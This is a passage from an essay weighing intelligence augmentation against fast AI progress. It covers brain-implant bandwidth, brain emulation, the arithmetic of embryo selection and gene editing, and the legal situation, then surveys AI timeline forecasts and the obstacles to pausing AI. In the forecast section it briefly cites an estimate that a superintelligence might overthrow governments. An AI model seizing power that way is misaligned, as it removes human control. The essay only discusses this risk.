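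A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Picking one square out of 32 takes five such choices, because 2^5 = 32, so a person who picks the right square once a second transmits 5 bits per second. English letters are fairly predictable, and a common estimate is that each carries about 1 bit. A fast typist at 120 words per minute, with five letters per word, therefore produces about 10 bits per second.

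The speeds of the implants can be put on the same scale. The figures marked "calculated" use the estimate for English and ignore errors.

| Channel | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Information reaching the senses | At least 1,000,000,000 | Zheng and Meister |
| Human behaviour | About 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speech implant, 56 words per minute | About 5 (calculated) | Card and colleagues |
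| Cursor control with the same implant | 2.9 | Card and colleagues |
| Typing implant, 22 words per minute | About 2 (calculated) | Scientific American |

Neuralink reports higher data rates. According to company figures cited in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an able-bodied person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10 bits per second, and several Neuralink participants have exceeded that range, one of them in his first week.

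A person can send information to a computer only as fast as they can decide what to send or as fast as the device can transmit it, whichever is slower. For a paralysed person, the device is the bottleneck, so a better one can improve their life a great deal. A healthy person with a mouse or keyboard can already send close to 10 bits per second. If people can't decide what to send much faster than that, a device that can transmit 200 bits per second will still deliver only about 10.

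Paradromics' *Clinical Study* advertises such a device. The company measured more than 200 bits per second from its implant, which it describes as 10 to 20 times the rate in Neuralink's or BrainGate's trials. But Paradromics measured how much information its hardware can carry, while the trials measured how fast people could use theirs. Checking Musk's forecast would be a fair test of whether thought is limited to about 10 bits per second. A participant who made deliberate choices at 100 bits per second would show that it isn't. If participants leveled off a little above 10, however many electrodes they had, that would suggest the limit is real.

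Defenders of faster interfaces can reply that behaviour is a poor measure of thought. A person may have a rich mental picture and spend ten minutes putting it into words. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines skipping that step. Bashkansky has joined Conduit, a company that trains models to turn signals recorded outside the skull into text. In a scenario set in 2027, a researcher glances at some plots and feels vaguely confused by the labels, and the model turns this into a clear request for an AI agent to fix them. By 2030, AI companies would train their systems to take in the encoded thoughts without any text.

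This would be a real gain if the encoded thoughts held detail that the person couldn't easily express. But it is hard to know how much of the request would come from the person, because the model would also rely on patterns in what people tend to say, much as the speech decoder does. The weaker the signal, the more it would rely on them. The user would then need to read and check the result, which would bring back the slow step.

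OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) similarly expects AI to interpret a user's intent from limited and noisy signals. A capable AI can indeed do a lot of work from a few bits of input, but that input can just as well be typed. Programmers already give agents a short instruction and leave them to work for hours. As AI gets better at guessing what people mean, the speed of the connection matters less.

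Faster input doesn't look much more promising. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain. The visual system is very good at absorbing words. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from decoding what Yudkowsky and Soares call the "data format" of thought.

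### Reaching more of the brain

Some developers think the main problem with implants is that they record too little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) says that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it, which is enough to steer a cursor but not to follow thoughts spread across many regions. The company sends ultrasound through the skull to track blood flow, which increases where neurons are active, and says the physics would allow a million separate measurement points. In June it published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain. This is an advance in imaging, but it does not show that the method can read thoughts. Blood flow also responds over seconds, much more slowly than neurons, which signal in thousandths of a second.

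Merge Labs would add proteins to neurons that make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. Its founders say ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and still show detail as small as a tenth of a millimetre. The company would probably have to deliver the proteins by gene therapy, and Core Memory reports that no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Blania expects the work to take many years. The company plans to begin with patients and later offer the device to everyone, since its founders see restoring abilities and adding new ones as a continuum.

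Neuralink's existing threads displace brain tissue where they go in. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a more radical design, in which technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity, and light would make them fire. The inventors include Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, who founded a rival company, Science Corporation, in 2021.

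Living cells could in principle make far more connections than wires can, but a patent doesn't show that those connections would be useful. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview of augmentation methods, who spent years researching the subject, warns that new connections in an injured adult brain sometimes make things worse. The reader thinks wrongly connected neurons are a bigger problem than too few neurons.

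### Connecting brain tissue to brain tissue

Benson-Tilsen doubts that engineers would know what to do next even if they solved all this and could read from and write to a million neurons at will. To make someone a better thinker, the computer would have to take in signals from the brain, transform them helpfully and send them back, and nobody knows how to write that program. Engineers could probably connect a calculator or an encyclopedia, but people already have those on their phones, and neither supplies the new ideas needed to solve a problem like alignment.

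One way round this is to leave the computing to neurons and use the electronics only as wiring. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long insulated fibres that carry signals between regions, compared with about a tenth in rodents. These fibres use a lot of energy and space, so communication between distant regions must be very useful. Electronic links might be faster and more compact. Evolution could not have produced them, so Algernon's law doesn't apply. The hope is that neurons would learn to use the extra connections, as they do when a brain develops.

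Benson-Tilsen estimates that present brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes are about a thousandth of that number, and the 25,000 in its reported plans would be a fortieth. Electrodes also tend to kill neurons where they enter, so inserting more of them could destroy some of the ability they are meant to add.

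An interface could also link two people's brains. In 2013, Rajesh Rao and colleagues at the University of Washington tried a very simple version without surgery, in which one person's imagined hand movement triggered a magnetic pulse that moved another person's hand. A much richer link might let people share ideas before they had found words for them. Benson-Tilsen thinks this could take perhaps a hundredth as many connections as extra wiring within one brain, so it may be feasible fairly soon, and he thinks that alone makes it worth trying. For comparison, the bundle that joins the two halves of a brain has roughly 200 million fibres.

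It isn't clear that two linked people could solve problems they couldn't solve by talking. If the link carried only deliberate messages, it would be limited to the same 10 bits per second as other forms of communication. To do better than talking, it would need to carry some of the much larger traffic inside each brain, and each brain would need to learn to interpret the other's.

Benson-Tilsen also considers extra brain tissue. Surgeons could implant more than 100 million neurons grown in a laboratory, or connect a brain electronically to tissue kept in a vat. The skull would not limit the size of tissue in a vat, but someone would first have to grow tissue that can do useful thinking.

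### Running a brain on a computer

Brain emulation, or uploading, goes furthest because it replaces the biological brain altogether. Engineers could run the emulation faster than a living brain, copy it, give it more hardware, and compare two versions to see whether a change had made one smarter. They could also inspect every part of it, though they might not understand what they saw.

According to Benson-Tilsen, researchers partly understand the processes inside a neuron that take less than a second but know little about those that take more than about five seconds. The slower processes are necessary for the kind of thinking that augmentation is meant to improve. An emulation that left them out might respond realistically for a moment but be unable to learn or follow a long argument. Testing the whole system at once would be extremely expensive, and tests of single parts are hard to interpret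 without knowing what each part should do.

One reader was more hopeful, pointing to forecasters on the prediction market Manifold who gave a 48% chance of brain emulation by 2039. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because people prefer to bet on questions that pay out soon.

Benson-Tilsen worries more that emulation might only partly succeed. A program that copied some of the brain's methods without being a person could be a major advance towards AGI, and its size would not be limited by a skull. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same concern about interfaces. If scientists began to decode how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use a partly understood version before the biologists could finish. Both projects could therefore hasten AGI and leave themselves less time, unless somebody had already stopped AI companies from using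 the results.

### The cyborg horse

Yudkowsky and Soares compare using brain-computer interfaces to keep pace with AI to building cyborg horses in 1908 to keep pace with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as the fastest racing car may be possible, but nobody would build one before racing cars existed, or at about the same time, even with a twenty-year head start. They still like interface research and want it to continue.

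The comparison has a weak point, since a horse gains nothing from better cars, while a person with an implant would have access to better AI, which is why merging is attractive. But the person's own thinking would still limit how fast work gets done. If a project takes 100 hours and 10 of them need that thinking, an AI that does everything else instantly makes the project ten times faster, and further improvements in the AI can't speed it up any more. A rival AI that can also do the last 10 hours of thinking has no such limit, and its owners would have little reason to wait for a human.

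To answer Yudkowsky and Soares, supporters of merging would have to show that a person and an AI together keep outperforming the same AI alone, even as the AI improves. In chess, strong players working with computers could beat computers alone for some years, but the programs eventually became so good that human advice rarely helped. Human judgement might stay useful for longer in work that machines can't check, such as deciding whether an alignment plan is sound. To help there, an implant would have to improve that judgement, but trials so far have measured only how fast people can communicate.

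Supporters could also argue for control instead of speed. People might accept slower systems as long as a human mind stayed part of every important decision. But governments would then have to stop anyone from running a faster AI without a human in it, which would require much of the surveillance and coercion that *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests a merger could make unnecessary.

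## Selecting and editing genes for intelligence

Genetic methods, unlike brain implants, don't depend on a theory of how the brain thinks, because researchers only have to compare people's genomes with their test scores. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls this copying nature's work, and writes that changing the genes a child starts life with "is the way that will work."

Algernon's law is also less of an obstacle here, because the helpful variants already exist in healthy people. Each has a tiny effect, so evolution has been slow to make it common, and no child has ever inherited most of them.

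### Heritability and polygenic scores

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins' IQs correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins' at 0.5, the simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 0.6. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) assumed a figure between 0.6 and 0.8 for IQ.

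A heritability of 0.7 means that genetic differences account for 70% of the variance in IQ within a group of people, not that genes supply 70 of a person's 100 IQ points. The figure changes with people's surroundings. If every child had the same upbringing, genes would explain nearly all the remaining differences.

To find the variants, researchers compare the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much higher, on average, people score for each extra copy of a variant. A polygenic score multiplies each estimate by the number of copies a person has (0, 1 or 2) and adds up the results. Its accuracy is the correlation r between the score and measured IQ, and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that it explains. The published scores that Karavani and colleagues reviewed explained about 5%, and a later one that Benson-Tilsen relies on explains more than 12%. Both figures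 are far below the heritability, partly because measuring thousands of tiny effects takes very large samples and partly because most scores leave out rare variants.

A score can predict well without measuring the effects of a person's own genes. Parents who pass on variants linked to long schooling may also keep many books at home, and the variants' weights in the score will reflect both influences. *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* points out that a variant with no effect in anyone can enter a score if it is more common in a group that does well for other reasons.

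This matters a lot for embryos, since siblings share the books and the ancestry. Companies sell comparisons between embryos from one family, so they have to test their scores on siblings, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains. Lin, Procopio and colleagues did this in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, using data on British twins followed from age 7 to 26. They found that about half of the scores' power to predict intelligence and school results came from differences between families. Scores for height and body mass index lost less of their predictive power when used to compare siblings.

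Scores also predict less accurately for people unlike those in the original studies, who were mostly of European descent. Many of the variants in a score are only markers that tend to sit near the variant that affects the trait, and the two may not be inherited together as often in another population. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a summary by one of the groups behind the 2019 study, scores for IQ work considerably worse outside European populations.

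### The gain from choosing among embryos

In fertility treatment, a clinic fertilises several eggs and grows the embryos for a few days. It can then take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score. A short derivation shows how much parents can expect to gain by implanting the embryo with the highest score.

1. A child's score is the average of the parents' scores plus a random part, which depends on which half of each parent's DNA the child gets.
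2. If the parents are unrelated and paired at random, the average of their two scores varies half as much as scores do in the whole population (half the variance).
3. The random part must supply the other half, or the population would become more alike every generation. The SD of siblings' scores is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the population's.
4. The highest of n random draws from a bell curve is, on average, E[max of n] SDs above the middle. This is 1.16 for 5 draws and 1.54 for 10.
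5. Each SD of score goes with r SDs of IQ, or 15 × r points.

Multiplying these together gives

expected gain = 15 × E[max of n] × r / √2 IQ points.

Selecting the highest-scoring of 10 embryos, using a score that explains 12% of the variation, gains about 5.7 points over choosing one at random (15 × 1.54 × 0.346 / 1.414, where 0.346 is r, the square root of 0.12). This assumes the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers. If it explains only half as much variation within families, r² falls to 0.06, r to 0.245 and the gain to 4.0 points.

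More embryos don't help much, because E[max of n] rises slowly. It is 3.24 for 1,000 embryos, so choosing from 1,000 instead of ten would only roughly double the gain. Karavani and colleagues give a median of five viable embryos per cycle, which cuts the gain from 5.7 points to 4.3, and some embryos that look viable will not lead to a birth. Parents may also care about other traits, and if they give equal weight to four unrelated ones, they can expect only half the gain on each.

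The result for any one child is very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues modelled a favourable case in which the score explains 15% of the variation in IQ and, together with the parents' IQs, accounts for all the genetic influence. A child of average parents, chosen from ten embryos, would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. The researchers also tested the method for height on 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

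Using a sperm donor with a high IQ is an older method than screening embryos, and it does better. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview gives a rule of thumb that a child's IQ is, on average, a quarter of the sum of the mother's IQ, the father's IQ and twice the population average. By this rule, an average woman who used a donor with an IQ of 160 would have children who averaged 115. That 15-point gain is more than twice what she could expect from screening ten embryos, though the child would not be her partner's.

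### What the companies claim

Estimates of the gain differ a lot, almost entirely because they use different values of r. The two middle columns of the table apply the formula above to each source's value of r².

| Share of IQ variation explained (r²) | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3%, in the 2019 simulations | 2.6 | 3.4 | Karavani and colleagues: about 2.5 from 5, 3 from 10 |
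| 4.9%, a later published score | 2.7 | 3.6 | Gusev: about 3.5 from 10 |
| 14%, a ceiling estimated from siblings | 4.6 | 6.1 | Gusev: 6 from 10 |
| 19%, a commercial score | 5.4 | 7.1 | Nucleus Genomics: 7.2 from 10 |
| 33%, a ceiling estimated from unrelated people | 7.1 | 9.4 | Gwern: 9 from 10 |

The optimistic ceiling in the last row comes from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis by the independent writer Gwern. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) had already made a forecast that still looks about right. They predicted that selection alone would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects on society over 50 years, and they expected much larger changes if scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

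Nucleus Genomics, an American startup, began offering a service for comparing embryos in June 2025 and announced new models in September 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company tested the models on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. It reports a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the best and worst of ten embryos. But parents who don't screen would get an average embryo rather than the worst one, so the gain from screening is half that, as the company acknowledges in its method.

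The company's arithmetic is sound if its score explains 19% of the variation between siblings. The geneticist Sasha Gusev gives a reason to doubt that figure in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Researchers can use data from siblings to estimate how much all the common variants together could explain, even before anyone has built the best possible score. A large study put this at 14% for IQ, and a score based on common variants shouldn't exceed that limit.

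Noisy tests may account for some of the conflict. Suppose people who take a short IQ test twice get scores that correlate at only 0.6. Then 40% of the variation in scores is noise, and a genetic score that explains 14% of the variation in test results would explain about 23% of the variation in underlying ability (0.14 / 0.6). Parents presumably care about ability, and on that scale a figure of 19% would be possible. The ceiling for ten embryos would rise from 6 points to about 8, so embryo selection would still be a weak method by Benson-Tilsen's cut-off of 15 points. For comparison, Gusev notes that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

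In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, found that Nucleus hadn't shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the company will appeal. Nobody has followed into adulthood any children who were selected for IQ as embryos, so every estimate in the table comes from a model. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that clinics shouldn't yet offer polygenic screening at all. Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that other professional bodies have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided.

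The critics are right about the advertising, but being unable to predict how one child will turn out doesn't mean selection has no effect on average. A gain of 4 points would be real across a thousand families, even though no single family could detect it. It would still be of little use to a plan that needs people far smarter than anyone alive.

### Ten standard deviations

Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score by only 1.09 SDs (1.54 / √2), whereas Benson-Tilsen wants to raise it by 10. He calculates that a score explaining more than 12% of the variation in IQ correlates with IQ at more than √(1/9), or one third, so raising the score by 10 SDs should raise IQ by at least 3.3 SDs, or 50 points.

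The multiplication is correct, but it uses the score's accuracy among unrelated people. If the score explains only half as much variation within families, 10 SDs of selection would add about 37 points, just short of the threshold for strong augmentation. Even a gain of 50 points would take a child of average parents only to 150, far below his target of 7 SDs above the mean. To reach that target with 10 SDs of selection, r would have to be 0.7, so the score would have to explain about half of all variation in IQ.

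Nobody has ever had a score 10 SDs above average, but a genome with that score would need no new variants. Suppose 10,000 variants each raise the score equally, and each is carried on half of all chromosomes. The average person then has 10,000 helpful copies of a possible 20,000, and one SD is about 71 copies, so a person at +10 SDs would have about 10,700. Biologists could try to assemble such a genome in several ways.

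*Iterated selection* repeats embryo selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles a person's paired chromosomes and passes on one of each pair. If scientists could make cultured cells go through meiosis, they could score the resulting cells, combine the best ones into new cells and start again. Choosing the best of ten each time would add 1.09 SDs a round, so reaching 10 SDs would take about nine rounds. In practice it would take more rounds, or a wider range of donors, because the cells grow more alike as selection goes on. Benson-Tilsen thinks the whole process might take a few months and cost roughly $100,000 once someone can induce meiosis in cultured cells.

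*Chromosome selection* could raise the score more than embryo selection because it selects smaller pieces of the genome. A good embryo usually has some bad chromosomes, which parents have to accept when they choose whole embryos. If all chromosomes contributed equally and a laboratory could pick the better of each parent's two copies, the score would rise by about 3.8 SDs, more than three times the gain from selecting among ten embryos. Picking the best two copies of each chromosome from ten donors would raise it by about 11 SDs. The laboratory would have to identify single chromosomes, move them between cells and assemble a complete set without damaging any.

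*Multiplex editing* changes DNA at many places in one cell. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short guide molecule to lead an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell's repair of the cut can introduce a chosen change. In the simple example above, an editor would have to make about 700 changes, or fewer if some variants have larger effects. Editing also requires better knowledge than selection of which variants cause an effect. When breeders or clinics select a marker, they also get the DNA around it, including the variant that causes the effect, but changing only the marker may have no effect.

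All three methods assume that the effects keep adding up linearly far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. Two variants that each help might do the same job, so having both is no better than having one. Other variants might help only up to a point, for instance if they all raise the brain's demand for energy. Some of the estimates may also be distorted in ways that geneticists don't yet understand. Gusev cites an analysis of British data in which the genetic effects on a person's own cognitive ability and the effects linked to the parents' genes were correlated at −0.59. Taken literally, this correlation means that variants that help the child think tend to go with worse results when the parents carry them. That would be very strange, and it is more probable that something is distorting the estimates.

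Animal breeding is the best evidence that the relationship between genetic score and trait can stay roughly linear. Farmers have pushed growth in chickens far beyond the range of the original birds, mostly by accumulating small effects. But they did this over many short generations and could discard failures in each one, and modern birds often have weak legs and hearts. Iterated selection would match the breeders' speed without the chance to see how each generation turned out. A more cautious programme might stop at 3 or 4 SDs of score, within the range of living people, and wait to see how the children did.

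### The state of the cell

An ideal DNA sequence is not enough to produce a healthy child. Chemical tags on the DNA, and the proteins it wraps around, control which genes a cell uses. Biologists call the pattern of these tags and proteins the cell's epigenetic state. A skin cell and a nerve cell have nearly the same DNA but very different epigenetic states.

When the body makes eggs and sperm, it erases the existing chemical tags on their DNA and writes a new pattern specific to each. For a small set of genes, the embryo uses only the mother's copy or only the father's, depending on these tags. Mistakes in the tags can be serious. A child who lacks working copies of certain genes from the father on chromosome 15 has Prader-Willi syndrome, even when the mother's copies are all present. The syndrome causes constant hunger and learning difficulties.

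Cells that have spent months in a dish don't have the right pattern. Benson-Tilsen divides the problem into finding out exactly which state leads to healthy development and putting a cell into that state. Neither part is fully solved, and he calls the second the main bottleneck for the whole route. By comparison, he thinks existing scores are good enough and that making a cell with the desired genome is probably not that hard.

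Chromosomes taken from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised embryos already have the right tags, so a laboratory that only sorted and combined those chromosomes might never need to rewrite the tags. This would favour chromosome selection over methods that keep cells in culture for many rounds.

### Editing adult brains

If editing worked on adults, it could help researchers who already know their field, and they could decide for themselves whether to accept the risk. But editing tools are hard to deliver to an adult brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, whereas an embryo begins as one cell. A barrier also keeps most large molecules in the blood from entering the brain. Doctors can use harmless viruses to carry the tools into cells, but the common ones hold very little, and the immune system may attack them on a second dose. Some cells would receive all the edits, some a few and others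 none.

Even if gene editors could be delivered perfectly to an adult's brain, they would arrive late. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is growing and are inactive by adulthood, and the periods in childhood when the brain learns most easily have passed. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for adult editing is a gain of 2 or 3 SDs. A gain of 3 SDs would take a researcher from an IQ of 130 to 175, but he names no experiment that has raised intelligence this way.

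Errors are also harder to deal with in a living brain, because nobody can read the DNA of its neurons and throw away the faulty ones. A laboratory can do this with edited cells it has grown, before making an embryo from them.

### Side effects, errors and consent

Many variants affect more than one trait. Gusev cites genetic correlations with IQ of 0.21 for autism and −0.25 for conscientiousness, so variants that go with higher IQ tend to go with slightly more autism and slightly less self-discipline. Gusev also calculates that choosing among ten embryos by a score for educational attainment might raise the child's risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of 1.4, for example from 1% to 1.4%.

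Such effects are small for embryo selection but would be larger with stronger methods. If the heritability of IQ is 0.6 and these correlations hold, a gain of 50 points would lower the genetic part of conscientiousness by about 1 SD and raise the inherited tendency to autism by about 0.9 SD. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview feared that genetic methods would produce people who were highly intelligent but also highly depressed, and therefore unproductive. Designers could include other traits in the score and hold them steady, though this would reduce the IQ gain and protect only against side effects that somebody has measured. Gusev acknowledges that the correlations may be weaker within families, which would reduce the danger.

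Editing can also introduce mistakes. The enzyme sometimes cuts at a similar sequence elsewhere, or the cell loses a piece of DNA while repairing the cut. Editing an embryo after it has begun to divide may change some cells but not others. If 1 in every 1,000 edits caused a harmful mistake, a hypothetical but fairly good rate, a cell with 700 edits would have about a 50% chance of at least one. Growing cells in culture for a long time is risky even without editing, because cells with mutations that make them divide faster gradually outnumber the others.

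The child who bears these risks can't consent to them. No child consents to its genes, and parents make other large decisions for their children, but those decisions don't usually involve an untested medical procedure whose effects may pass to grandchildren. Benson-Tilsen lists the lack of consent as a real problem and replies that the same methods could give the child genes for exceptional health and sanity. That would be a strong answer if scores for health and sanity were reliable, but they have many of the same weaknesses as scores for IQ.

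Philosophers have argued for decades over a moral difference between selecting embryos and editing them. A child born from a selected embryo would not exist if the parents had chosen another, so the choice can hardly have made that child worse off. An edited embryo might have become a healthy child without the edit, so an edit that goes wrong harms that particular person. This difference makes ordinary embryo selection much easier to defend, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should create a child by a method with a high risk of disease.

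### Companies and the law

The companies that sell embryo screening don't expect editing to replace it soon. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of the screening company Herasight says that multiplex editing "may be quite a few years away". Startups that want to edit embryos mostly say they aim to prevent disease. In 2025, one of them, Preventive, announced about $30 million for research into whether embryo editing can be made safe. Learning to correct one faulty gene reliably would be a useful step, but a large gain in IQ would take hundreds of edits.

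Embryo screening, including for IQ, is legal in the United States, and no federal law makes it a crime to edit an embryo. But a clinical trial needs permission from the FDA, and since 2015 Congress has used the agency's annual funding law to stop it from considering any trial that involves embryos with deliberate heritable changes. Congress must renew the ban every year, so it could lapse without being repealed.

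Britain is stricter. Its fertility regulator lets clinics test embryos only for serious medical conditions, so a clinic can't offer to choose one by predicted IQ. Scientists can edit embryos for research under licence but can't implant them. In China, the biophysicist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A court sent him to prison for three years, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

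Iterated selection fits these rules awkwardly, because it could produce an unprecedented genome without anyone editing DNA. It would still be illegal in Britain, where the law allows clinics to start a pregnancy only with eggs from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes. In the United States, lawyers could argue about whether the result counts as a deliberate heritable change, but a laboratory would probably need the FDA's permission to make a baby from cells it had grown and altered for months.

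## How much time AI leaves, and whether it can be slowed

The strongest genetic methods don't exist yet, and the first children born using them would still have to grow up. Those children could help with alignment only if dangerous AI takes long enough to arrive, either because it is harder to build than it looks or because governments and companies slow its development.

### Forecasts of different events

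In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, moved its AI forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI substantially. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

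Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone multiplies the pace by 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. But METR wouldn't be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and by the same arithmetic the low end would mean an AI speed-up of only about 1.2. The forecasters' simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Much of the data behind these extrapolations comes from one company, and some of it is self-reported, which they admit may make it too optimistic.

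Two of the group's members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, pushed their AI timelines back in 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026).

A much larger panel expects AGI decades later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. To count as AGI, a system has to be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

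Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, falls in between. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI finds better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, which produces better AI, until ten years of progress happen in perhaps six months. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that this feedback loop would run for long. His median date for full automation is 2040.

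The views of Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, are closer to Kokotajlo's. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
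| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | No slowing down |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
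| Median expert | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Median superforecaster | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |

These dates can't be compared directly because they refer to different events. The panel's definition requires a product that people can buy, so a dangerous model that a company used only internally would not count. Its experts were also predicting when most of their colleagues would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be well after it did.

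The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s, while the chance by 2039 falls from 25% to about 20%. So Erdil, who argued for the slower side of the debate, gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about the same chance as the median expert gives recognised AGI by 2039.

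The survey took place before much of the acceleration that alarmed the AI Futures Project, and there were already signs that the panel expected too little progress. METR measures the length of the software tasks, in hours of expert human work, that AI can complete 80% of the time. The median expert predicted that this would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models. That is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but hardly enough to move them to 2027, because outperforming professionals in every office job takes much more than being good at software tasks.

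The automation of AI research probably matters most for the augmentation plan, because AI progress could then become too fast for anyone to respond. This automation might be one year away or more than twenty. If it is one year away, no method of augmentation can arrive first unless people deliberately delay AI.

### Why slowing down is hard

A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals without changing the overall pace much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that companies racing for market share and investors' money should not set their own speed limits. He was writing about Anthropic. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company later raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, the largest debut ever.

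A government that restrains its own companies faces the same problem with other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

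Even these leads may be overestimates. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, above all but one of its American rivals, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Companies can keep their best models to themselves, so scores for public models don't establish who is ahead. But secrecy protects a company's lead only if rivals can't steal its work. Christiano warns that China could steal a superintelligence from an American company partway through an intelligence explosion, and that it could then be too risky for American companies to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. He wants American companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their secrets.

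Moonshot also promised to publish Kimi's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can run and modify an open-weight model, and no government can recall it. A halt to training would therefore leave people with at least the best model already published, which they could keep adapting.

Limits on computing power, such as Aguirre's caps, also become less effective as researchers learn to build equally capable AI with less computing power. AI that speeds up AI research would weaken these limits faster.

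Finally, each side has to know that the others have stopped. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The company said the leading laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Missiles are large and hard to build in secret, but from outside, a data centre training a new AI looks much like one running an old AI, and an important new algorithm might fit on a few pages.

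### Technologies people chose not to build

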